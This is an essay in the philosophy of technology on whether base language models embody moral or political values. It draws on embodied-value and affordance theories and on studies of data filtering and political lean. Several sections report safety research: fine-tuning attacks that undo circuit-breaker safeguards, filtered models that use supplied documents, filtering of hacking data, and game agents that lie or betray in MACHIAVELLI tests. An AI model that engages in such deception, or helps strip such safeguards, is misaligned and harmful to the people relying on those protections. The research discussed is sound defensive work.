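Winner offers examples, but no test. The most widely discussed test comes from the philosophers of technology Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel, in Kroes and van de Poel (2014), *Can technology embody values?*. On their account, an artifact x embodies a value V if x's designed properties have the potential to achieve or contribute to V, in appropriate circumstances, because its designers designed x for V. This comes to three requirements:

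1. Design: the designers designed x for V.
2. Effect: using x is conducive to V.
3. Connection: x is conducive to V *because* they designed it for V.

A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue because nobody designed it for killing. A badly made pacemaker does not embody the value its designers intended, the patient's well-being, because it fails to deliver it.

The account distinguishes three kinds of values that people tend to confuse. *Intended* values are those designers aim at. *Realised* values are those that come about in use. *Embodied* values are those that designers intended and that proper use would realise. Van de Poel argues that we cannot learn about an artifact from intended or realised values alone. An intention belongs to the designer, and a single crash by a self-driving car may be due to freak circumstances rather than the car.

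"Proper use" means use according to a *use plan*, a description of how to use an artifact to reach certain goals. Van de Poel treats an artifact as a physical structure plus a use plan, so two physically identical artifacts can embody different values if their use plans differ. Users who invent a new plan and pass it on to others count as redesigning the artifact. Someone who holds the instrumental theory could like this result, because it makes a base model's values depend partly on what people publish about how to use it.

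In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to AI systems. He says these systems have five kinds of components: technical artifacts, human agents, institutions (the rules that people follow), artificial agents, and technical norms (the rules, in code, that govern the artificial agents). Because people rarely design such a system as a whole, he relaxes the design requirement. In his version, a system embodies a value V if the components that people designed for V make the system conducive to V.

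Artificial agents, in his sense, are autonomous, interactive and adaptive. Because they adapt, they can lose a value that their designers gave them, which he calls "disembodying" the value. A base model with fixed weights does not adapt between uses, and without further software it only returns text, so it is closer to an ordinary technical artifact. But he also says that agents built from the bottom up to acquire values from their environment initially embody none, even if they can represent values and reason about them. This applies to a base model too, since it acquires nearly everything it has from text. On this account, any value it embodies must come from something its developers did on purpose.

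### Choosing data as a way of designing

Developers' deliberate choices are mostly about which text to train on. They pick sources and languages, filter pages for quality and abuse, remove duplicates, and decide how much of each kind of text to include. They can usually make the same decision for very different reasons. The reasons below are illustrations, not reports of any company's motives.

| Choice | A reason about capability | A reason that would count as designing for a moral value |
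|---|---|---|
| Sources | Varied text improves prediction | Leaving out private forums protects their members |
| Languages | Most of the tests are in English | Swahili speakers should get a usable model |
| Quality filter | Textbook-like pages raise test scores | Readers should not get dangerous medical advice |
| Toxicity filter | Abusive pages teach little that the tests measure | The model should not demean people |
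| Deduplication | Repeated pages waste computation | The model should not recite personal details |
| Mixture weights | More code raises coding scores | Small communities should not vanish among large ones |

Two developers could therefore produce exactly the same weights, one for the reasons in the middle column and the other for those in the right column. On Kroes and van de Poel's account, only the second model could embody the moral value, which is odd if embodied values are meant to be properties of the artifact. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects on similar grounds that the account makes values "epistemically opaque". Testing could not tell the two models apart, so one would need the developers' records, which few developers publish.

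The Allen Institute for AI publishes a lot, so its quality filter for Olmo 3, which drops the worst web pages and repeats the best, is a good test case. The filter meets the design requirement for capability, because the team judged its choices by capability. It plausibly meets the other two requirements for capability as well, if better pages make a better model. It does not meet the design requirement for fairness, piety or any political outlook, because nobody designed it for those.

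The definition does not say how far up a chain of purposes to look, so one could object that the filter was indirectly designed for human well-being, because the team wanted a capable model in order to help people. But if the remotest purpose counts, nearly every product meets the design requirement for well-being, since most manufacturers hope their customers will be better off.

Still, ranking pages by "quality" is not purely technical, because it means preferring some kinds of writing to others. The ranking may embody a standard of good prose or reliable information even if it embodies no moral value. Similarly, if ten thousand websites copy a prayer, the copying is evidence that people care about it, but a developer who deduplicates the training data counts it once. The same developer may then repeat a well-written physics page seven times in the training data. Both steps can be sensible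 engineering, but together they replace the public's weighting of texts with the developer's.

A toxicity filter can more easily meet the design requirement, but it may not have the intended effect. Suppose a developer wants a model that does not demean gay people, and drops every page that contains a word from a list of slurs. This removes abusive pages, but also pages where gay writers use those words about themselves or describe the abuse they have suffered. If the model ends up with less hostile text but also a poorer picture of gay people's lives, it may, like the pacemaker, fail to embody the value its designers intended. Only experiments comparing models trained with and without the filter can show whether this happens.

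### A tilt that nobody intended

The harder case is a tilt that no developer had in mind. Such a tilt can easily arise, as a calculation with the numbers from Olmo 3's example shows. Suppose the developers drop the bottom 40% of pages, include the top 5% seven times and keep the rest once each. For every 100 original pages, they train on 55 ordinary pages and 5 × 7 = 35 copies of the best ones, which makes 90. Now suppose that one group of people wrote 10 of the original 100 pages in a style that the quality score undervalues, so that on average 6 fall into the bottom 40%, 3.9 into the middle and 0.1 into the top 5%. The group then contributes 3.9 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.6 of the 90 pages, and its share of the text drops from 10% to about 5%.

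If the model then writes less like these people, or less accurately about them, this is a side effect on Kroes and van de Poel's account. Van de Poel discusses a similar case, a recommender system that its designers built to serve customers but that systematically pushes them into echo chambers. He concedes that it might seem mistaken to deny that the system embodies a disvalue. But he keeps the intention requirement, arguing that without it the bread knife would embody killing and artifacts in general would embody far too many values.

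The bread knife example does not really support this. Killing is not part of the knife's use plan, so a rule that counts only the systematic effects of *proper* use would exclude it without mentioning intentions. The same rule would include the echo chambers, which arise when customers use the system as its designers intended. It would also include the group's halved share, if that systematically affects what the model writes. The rule is hard to apply to base models because "proper use" of a text predictor covers almost anything. A tilt might appear when people use the model to write fiction and disappear when they use it to sort documents.

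Other philosophers have dropped the requirement of intention. Heyndels allows harmful functions that nobody intended to make an artifact value-laden. Klenk proposes looking at the actions an artifact makes more likely, and Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, favors this approach over accounts based on designed properties. Winner's example of the tomato harvester also supports this view. If agricultural research can embody a social order without anyone plotting it, so can a quality score that engineers tuned on the kind of writing they were used to.

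If a model matches its training text, its tilt is a flaw only relative to some further purpose, such as serving as raw material for an assistant that everyone can use. The tilt is a flaw if the developer announced that purpose, but not if the developer promised only a model of this particular corpus.

The verdict also changes over time. Van de Poel holds that once a bad effect occurs systematically, lack of intent is no longer enough, and the designers acquire an obligation to design against it. Suppose the developers learn that their score halves the group's share and use it again for the next model. They still have not designed the model to produce that result, so on his account it fails to embody fairness rather than embodying unfairness. This distinction is useful for judging the developers, but it matters much less for deciding whether the model is neutral, since the people who use it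 get the same text either way.

### AI that represents moral values

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) try to refute Pitt on his own terms. They argue that if a bridge has no values because it makes no decisions, that reason does not apply to AI systems that choose between options.

They require a system to have an internal model of morality that ranks the available options and reliably steers it toward the better ones. Their example is a customer in a bookshop who could smuggle out a book unseen. A system with a model of honesty ranks putting the book back above stealing it. Making choices that happen to fit a value is not enough for them. A cash machine displays the right balance, but it contains no representation of honesty.

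Swoboda and Lauwaert discuss two ways to build such a system, using results that other researchers obtained on MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games with labels for lying, killing, stealing and other wrongs. In the first, called an "artificial conscience", researchers fine-tune a language model on people's moral judgments of everyday situations and have it score each action open to a game-playing agent. The worse the score, the less likely the agent is to take the action. With the conscience, the agent behaved better in ten categories but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the training judgments did not clearly mark white lies as wrong, which would mean the agent inherited this gap from the data. The second way is to tell a language model in the prompt to be kind, honest and unselfish. GPT-4 with such a prompt did slightly worse on deception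 and better on everything else.

These results support the claim that *some* AI systems can embody moral values, but neither method tests a base model. Researchers add the conscience as a component and fine-tune it for that role. The ethical prompt doesn't change the model, and GPT-4 had already been post-trained. Someone else could tell the same model to be ruthless, so the result with the ethical prompt is better evidence about the model and prompt together than about the model alone.

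Swoboda and Lauwaert's argument doesn't cover base models. It concerns agents that pursue goals in an environment, and they set aside values that a system has because of its training data, which is where most of a base model's values would have to come from. They also take no position on whether a value must be intended to count.

A base model meets part of Swoboda and Lauwaert's requirement, since it represents honesty well enough to write an honest customer. It also ranks options, but by how likely each is to come next in the text. After the opening of a story about a scrupulous student, it will write that the character puts the book back on the shelf, and after the opening of a heist novel, that the book goes into the bag. To have honesty in their sense, the model would need to reliably prefer the honest continuation even when the preceding text makes a dishonest one more likely, which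 a model that predicts accurately cannot do.

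## What does a base model make easy or hard to do?

Van de Poel looks for embodied values in a designer's purpose, and Swoboda and Lauwaert look for them in a system's internal ranking of right and wrong. Other philosophers start from what an artifact lets people do. Their main concept is the affordance, an action that an object makes possible, easier or harder for a particular user.

### Affordances and their degrees

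The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. Harrington quotes his 1966 book *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*, where Gibson says he chose it "as a substitute for values", a word that carried old associations. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same bench can be a seat for one and not the other. Penguin Random House's *How Artifacts Afford* credits the designer Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) with bringing the idea from psychology into design. In one of Norman's examples, a chair affords lifting to a strong person but not to a weak one.

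Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, object to treating affordance as a yes-or-no matter and propose six terms instead. Each term is a verb that names a kind or degree of constraint, though it sounds like something a person does. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Term | Everyday example | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An optional field on a form | Results improve if the user supplies a few sample texts |
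| Demand | A compulsory field | The prompt must fit the model's maximum length |
| Encourage | A wide, well-lit path | Text with a high probability under a plain prompt |
| Discourage | A childproof cap | Text that takes careful prompting |
| Refuse | A locked door | Text that depends on facts the model never learned |
| Allow | Blank paper, for writing or drawing | Two continuations that are about equally likely |

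In 2015, the sociology site The Society Pages discussed Facebook's gender field. Users had to choose from a menu that included options besides "male" and "female" but didn't let them write their own. In the table's terms, the field demanded an answer, allowed those on the menu and refused any others.

"Refuse" has a stricter meaning here than it does for chatbots. An assistant that declines a request but answers once the user rephrases it has only discouraged the request.

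The same object can encourage an action for one person and refuse it for another. In the interview *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (Laddapong, 2021), the sociologist Jenny Davis explains that the six terms describe how a technology affords, and three conditions describe for whom and under what circumstances. The conditions are perception, dexterity, and cultural and institutional legitimacy. To use a base model for a task, someone has to know that it can do the task, be able to write a prompt that gets it to do so, and have permission to use it that way.

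### Values without a designer's intention

Klenk uses affordances to define embodied value. On his account, an artifact embodies a value if and only if it gives some group of people, under some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. An AK-47 makes killing easy for anyone who wants to kill. There is reason to oppose that ability, so the rifle embodies a negative value, whatever its designer intended.

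This removes the odd case in which identical weights carry different values because their developers had different reasons for producing them. If the weights and the circumstances are the same, the affordances are the same, and so are the values. Researchers can also look for those values by testing the model, without the developer's records. The values can change after the design is finished, because people find new uses. Klenk mentions portable cassette players, which people used to play religious sermons.

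An affordance does not depend on anyone using it. A rifle on an uninhabited planet still has the affordance of shooting, because someone who picked it up could fire it. Similarly, a base model that nobody runs would still produce some texts more readily than others if someone ran it.

Klenk argues that an artifact's physical properties and its context are both necessary for its value, and that neither has priority. This answers the objection that a value that depends on users and circumstances isn't in the artifact. It won't persuade Pitt, who takes a value to be an endorsement that motivates someone, because making an action easy is not endorsing it. But Pitt can reject Klenk's use of "value" and still accept every fact about what the rifle or the model makes easy. Those facts matter for the instrumental theory too, because Feenberg's first sense of neutrality is indifference to ends.

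### Probability as a measure of ease

How easy or hard a technology makes something can be measured unusually precisely in language models. A continuation's probability under a plain prompt measures how easily the model produces it. The amount of extra prompting needed to get a different continuation measures how much effort that one takes.

Take an invented example. The prompt is "The wedding took place in a", continuation A is "church" with probability 0.30, and continuation B is "temple" with probability 0.03. The odds are 10 to 1 in favour of "church". In bits, the gap is

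log₂(0.30 / 0.03) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3.

Now the user adds a sentence saying that the couple live in Chennai. If the new sentence favours "temple" over "church" by a factor k, then

new odds of A to B = old odds / k.

With k = 10 the two words are equally likely.

| How strongly the added text favours "temple" | Odds, church to temple | "Temple" as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (k = 1) | 10 to 1 | 9% |
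| Tenfold (3.3 bits) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ninetyfold (6.5 bits) | 1 to 9 | 90% |

This model is steerable, but it favors some settings over others. A user who wants a wedding story set in a temple can get one by adding a short sentence to the prompt, which supports the instrumentalist view. A church is easier to get because the model often produces one without being asked. If a company generates 100,000 wedding stories from the plain prompt, about 30,000 will open in a church and 3,000 in a temple, although nobody at the company asked for that ratio.

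A user could also rerun the plain prompt. In ten tries, the chance of seeing "church" at least once is 97%, and the chance of seeing "temple" is 26%.

The measure is harder to apply to anything longer than a word. Many different sentences can describe a temple wedding, so researchers have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing. There is also no single plain prompt. Changing the wording to "The wedding was held at the" might change the odds, so a claim about a tilt is much stronger if it holds across many phrasings.

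The program that picks the words matters as well. Most such programs have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the odds between two possible next tokens:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

At T = 0.5, the model's 10 to 1 odds become 100 to 1. If the program always takes the most likely token, "temple" never appears under this prompt. Some programs also discard unlikely tokens before choosing. Such settings can turn an output that is unlikely under the weights into one that the finished product never produces, and the people who chose the settings then share the responsibility.

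### Easy for whom?

A command often works badly with a base model, because the model may continue it as part of a list of commands. A novice who types "Write about a temple wedding" may get a second writing exercise instead of a story. Someone experienced with base models will write the opening of the kind of document they want, perhaps after several samples of it. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 against the word "temple", and two such additions to the prompt each favour it tenfold. If their effects multiply, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour.

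Skill is only part of the difference. A novice who has no particular wedding in mind may not notice that the model has supplied a church, and so can't correct it. Someone whose family marries in temples will notice at once, but has to add the extra sentence every time. Each addition takes little effort, but the same people have to make it again and again. The default has the most effect on users who don't specify the kind of wedding.

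Languages with little training text are a harder problem, because a prompt can only draw on what the model has learned. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each sentence a model writes has a 0.98 probability of being free of errors in a language with plenty of training text and 0.85 in a language with little. If the errors are independent, a ten-sentence letter will have no errors 82% of the time in the first language and 20% of the time in the second. Speakers of the second language would need about five attempts to get each error-free letter, and would have to read every attempt closely.

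Better prompting won't fully close this gap. Adding "in Chennai" steers the model because it has already learned about temples. If it has never learned the ordinary word for "tenancy" in a language, the user has to teach it the word, for example with a glossary at the top of the prompt. Tokenizers also tend to split words from less common languages into more pieces, so the same letter takes more computation and takes up more of the space available for the prompt.

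### Making something hard by leaving it out

Developers can deliberately create such a gap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text before training would keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, with no instruction tuning.

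The team trained one model on all the documents. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the flagged midtraining documents and removed only those it labeled relevant, or 4.96% of the total. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

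The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on specialised but harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. A model could score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model never saw the options together, and compared the probability it gave each answer, corrected for length. This is very close to measuring ease by probability, as in the wedding example.

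On the second test, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. The team found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, but it quickly wore off even when the team trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. In Davis's terms, circuit breaking discourages the use of knowledge that is still there, while filtering comes much closer to refusal.

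Filtering the training data keeps knowledge from users only under certain conditions. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it and did well. A user who already has the right document can therefore do something with the same weights that a user without it can't. Circuit breaking made supplied documents harder to use, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood further training together with a supplied document.

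How easy a base model is to use for a given purpose also depends on the user's money and expertise. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, and note that the question set and documents they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. They also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. An approved vaccine researcher could then get an answer from the same model that a stranger could not, which would be an example of Davis's institutional legitimacy.

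The classifier would have kept nearly half (47%) of the midtraining documents that the strict filter removed. The team preferred removing too much text to removing too little, and says that losing so much might affect the models in ways that standard tests miss. The models were also fairly small, and multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm.

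O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that filtering can remove precise facts that appear in few documents, but not tendencies that require no special knowledge, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

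The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking, in a much larger model whose weights it planned to publish after the launch. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

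The removal therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, which would otherwise have been 57.2 percentage points.

This comparison doesn't isolate the base model's effect, because Moonshot made cuts at more than one stage of training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related material from both the midtraining data and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, and Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that the company did not repeat pretraining. These accounts are consistent if Moonshot ran new midtraining on K3's pretrained weights. In that case, whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining would have remained, and the 9.5-point drop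 would combine a change to the base model with a change to post-training. The published scores don't show how much each contributed.

Even so, the difference from *Deep Ignorance* makes sense. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability came from broad coding data. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. A developer can remove a specialised body of facts and leave most of biology intact, but can't remove everything that helps a hacker without also making the model less useful to honest programmers.

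Maier reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to keep openly available weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that the company also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code. Moonshot did not try to reduce the model's hacking ability to a low level. So it was choosing how easy the model would make hacking, with both attackers and defenders in mind. That choice is hard to describe as neutral, even for someone who thinks all the blame for an attack lies with the attacker.

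### Are affordances too cheap?

Klenk admits that even a spoon affords killing, citing a film in which a murderer spends years hitting his victim with one. If every affordance counted equally, a spoon would embody the same disvalue as a rifle. A base model normally gives every possible token some probability above zero, so it can produce any text. It would therefore embody every value anyone has put into words, along with its opposite, and the claim that it embodies values would be empty.

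Klenk argues that the spoon and the rifle differ in how likely an attempt is to succeed, though he leaves some details open. Tollon finds this account insufficient and proposes grading affordances by their force and asking whether they are meaningful to the people concerned. Davis's six terms also give a rough grading.

A base model's probabilities allow a much finer grading of how easy each output is to produce. Suppose a model gives each token of one twenty-token slogan an average probability of a half, and each token of another a probability of one in a thousand. The first slogan has a surprisal of 20 bits and the second about 200. A computer generating a thousand attempts a second would produce the first in about 17 minutes on average, while the second would take far longer than the age of the universe. The model can produce both, but only the first is easy to get without help from the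 prompt.

Grading how easy a model makes a task also requires comparing the model with the user's next best option. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could often use the search tool directly, so the model adds little. By this standard, a model that writes fluent English adds little for a professional English writer but a lot for someone who has to complain to a landlord in a second language.

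Measuring an affordance in bits also doesn't show whether it is good or bad. Klenk's definition requires a reason to welcome or oppose the ability, and that reason has to come from ethics. A model may assign a much higher probability to "the cat sat on the mat" than to "the cat sat on the mast", but hardly anyone has a reason to welcome or oppose that difference.

The instrumentalist can still reply that all tools are better for some tasks than others, as a hammer is better for nails than for screws. This is a good reply to the claim that unevenness alone proves a tool carries a value. It works less well when a tool serves some disputed ends better than others, or some groups better than others with an equal claim to be served. A hammer can hang a crucifix as easily as a portrait of Lenin, but the model in the invented example writes a church wedding ten times as readily as a temple wedding.

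## Do base models lean politically or morally?

Most research on political leanings in language models borrows questionnaires written for people. Researchers present statements such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers", record whether the model agrees with each one, and add up the answers to place the model between left and right. Assistants usually answer, but a base model may just continue the questionnaire with another statement. A score near the centre may therefore mean that the model's leanings are moderate, or that its answers had nothing to do with the questions.

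### Getting answers out of a text predictor

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reports the results of giving 11 political tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Rozado ended his prompts with phrases such as "I select the answer:" to nudge the models into choosing. Even so, 42% of their replies contained no usable answer, compared with 11% for assistants. A chat model matched the replies to the answers each test allows. When Rozado checked samples by hand, he agreed with the matches 93% of the time for assistants but only 56% of the time for base models.

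Many researchers avoid unusable replies by working with log-probabilities. They label the permitted answers A, B, C and so on, read off the probability that the model gives each letter as the next token, and rescale these so that they add up to 1:

share of answer A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + …)

This forced choice always produces a result, even if the model assigns nearly all its probability to something other than the letters.

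Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested the method on 43 models with 25 questions from a US census survey. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, whatever they stand for. It will seem to be 70% in favour of a policy if A means "support" and 70% against it if A means "oppose". Averaging over both orders gives 50%, which looks like perfect balance but only shows that the model ignored the question. With this kind of averaging, the base models spread their probability almost evenly over the answers, regardless of their size or training data.

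Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered no to all 1,222 questions. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements, such a model would score exactly in the centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found the same effect in multiple-choice tests of instruction-tuned models. When the answers are shuffled, a model that ignores their content ends up in the middle, so a score near the centre mainly indicates a weak signal.

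Noise also shrinks a real lean. If a share n of the answers is random, and random answers average out to the centre, then

measured lean = (1 − n) × lean of the remaining answers.

A model that answers 80% of the questions at random and leans 5 points left on the rest will score 1 point left, the same as a model that answers every question coherently and leans 1 point left.

One remedy is to ask each question in many wordings, including a negated one, since a model that responds to the content should reverse its answer when the statement is negated. Another is to let the model write freely about a topic such as housing and have people, or another model, label the text as left, right or neither. Free text suits base models better, but the result then depends partly on the labeler.

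### Studies from 2023 and 2024

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used log-probabilities to compare nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls. They treated the answers to a question as points on a line, for example from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and measured how far a model's probability would have to move along it to match a group's answers. For a question with N answers,

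alignment = 1 − (average distance moved) / (N − 1),

so that 1 is a perfect match. The four base models came closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's fine-tuned models came closer to liberals, graduates and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues add that they don't take models to have opinions of their own, only to reflect those of the people who shaped them.

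The differences for the base models were slight. The GPT-3 base model davinci scored 0.792 for moderates, 0.774 for liberals and 0.773 for conservatives. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a simple explanation for such patterns. If a model's answers are close to evenly spread, the groups whose answers are most evenly spread will look best represented, whatever text the model learned from. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the answer options shuffled and reached the same results, but this doesn't answer the objection, because shuffling is what makes base models' answers look uniform. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that base models reflect the views of moderate churchgoers on low incomes.

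Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested 14 language models on the Political Compass, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic axis and a social one. Text-generating models responded to each statement in their own words, and a classifier judged whether each response agreed. The models fell in all four quadrants. For example, the largest GPT-3 model strongly agreed with a statement about the advantages of a one-party state, while GPT-2 responded to it by defending elections. On axes that run from −10 to 10, the models were on average about 3 points from the centre on social questions and less than 1 point on economic ones.

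These results don't transfer directly to today's base models. The 14 models tested included ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are assistants, and several older models that fill in blanks instead of continuing text. The team also discarded responses that the classifier was unsure about, so the scores cover only those that took a fairly clear side. Still, the spread of scores counts against the idea that pretraining always leads to the political centre. Feng and colleagues suggested that models trained largely on books were more socially conservative than models trained on the web because older books are more conservative than web pages.

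By contrast, the five base models Rozado tested in 2024 scored close to the centre on political tests, while most of the 24 assistants leaned left. The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a fake model he included that picked answers at random. He points out that a test-taker can score in the centre by giving moderate answers throughout, or by giving left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out, and he thinks the base models did the latter.

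He concluded that he couldn't tell whether the assistants' lean came from pretraining or fine-tuning. The base models' centrist scores suggest fine-tuning. But a base model might have absorbed a lean from its corpus and be too incoherent to show it on a test. Politically neutral fine-tuning that only taught the model to answer questions would then reveal the lean.

### Policy advice and political posts

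Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, therefore also analyzed free text. He had 20 assistants and six base models write policy recommendations for the United States on 27 topics and comment on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. He then counted phrases that members of one party in Congress use much more often than members of the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. He also used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and to label the tone of each comment.

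The base models leaned left on all three measures, but more mildly than the assistants. The same models again scored near the centre on three political orientation tests, even with sample questions and answers before each test question to help them.

Each measure has weaknesses. In a sample of a million news articles, the phrase count correlated at 0.80 with an outside rating of the outlets' politics. But Rozado concedes that Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English, and a model he deliberately trained on conservative writing used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. The other two measures depend on what GPT-4o mini counts as "centrist" or "neutral", and the larger GPT-4o was among the most left-leaning assistants in his ranking. Since word counts and model judgments are unlikely to fail in the same way, their agreement is fairly good evidence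 of the direction of the lean. Its size is much less certain, because incoherent text would make it look smaller.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, tested models on 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians from 23 countries. They used five multiple-choice prompts to ask for a model's stance on each post. They also had the model write a reply and a comment, which another model classified. Where they compared base and fine-tuned versions of a model, the fine-tuned version gave neutral answers more often. The share rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

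Fine-tuning can thus make a model take sides less often but lean further left when it does. The low figures for base models don't prove that they are opinionated, because a model that favors certain labels regardless of the question may rarely pick "neutral", just as the OLMo model never picked "yes".

### The politics of the training text

If base models lean left, the corpus is the obvious place to look for the cause. Rozado considered Wikipedia, journalism and academic papers, but these probably make up only a small part of a typical corpus, and he left the question open. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training text directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026).

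Researchers chose Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, three base models whose training corpora do not overlap. They drew a random sample of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each corpus, leaving out collections of code and mathematics and any text that wasn't in English. They also examined two sets of text from Olmo 3's post-training. Two language models then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

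| Text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
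| Olmo 3 comparisons | Preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The great majority of documents were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere. Post-training text contained less political content, but that content was more one-sided.

The classifier's labels are imperfect. On news articles that people had already rated, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left to right may be higher. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. The error rate is presumably lower for documents such as recipes, but when about 94% of a corpus is neutral, even a low rate could account for a good share of the documents labelled political. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet,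 without the classifier, and again found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

To measure the models' stances, they took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each statement bears on one or more of eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection. They combined six versions of every statement, including a negated and a reversed one, with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A stance of 1 means that a model always supports a policy, −1 that it always opposes it, and 0 that it wavers.

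For the corpora, they had a classifier find the documents that support or oppose each policy, and calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. With 300 documents for a policy and 100 against, for example, the stance is 0.5.

The eight stances of the Olmo 3 base model correlated at 0.92 with those of its pretraining text and at 0.91 with those of its midtraining text. The figure for Falcon 2 was 0.88. Fine-tuning added little, since Olmo 3's correlation with its post-training text was 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference optimisation. The base models' stances were weaker than the tuned models' but mostly in the same direction, favouring welfare and environmental protection and opposing restrictions on migration.

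Pythia was the exception. Its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93), which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. Pythia also slightly favoured restricting migration, although its corpus had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the four. This doesn't fit a simple rule that more left-leaning documents make a model more left-leaning, but Pythia's noisy answers make it a poor test of that rule.

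Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal". Each one rests on only eight points. There is also a less obvious problem, which is that the four corpora resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

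0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77.

Olmo 3 would therefore have matched a rival model's training corpus quite well too. The results fit the idea that each model follows its own corpus, but they fit almost equally well with the idea that both the models and the corpora reflect what people generally write on the web. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that change only the corpus.

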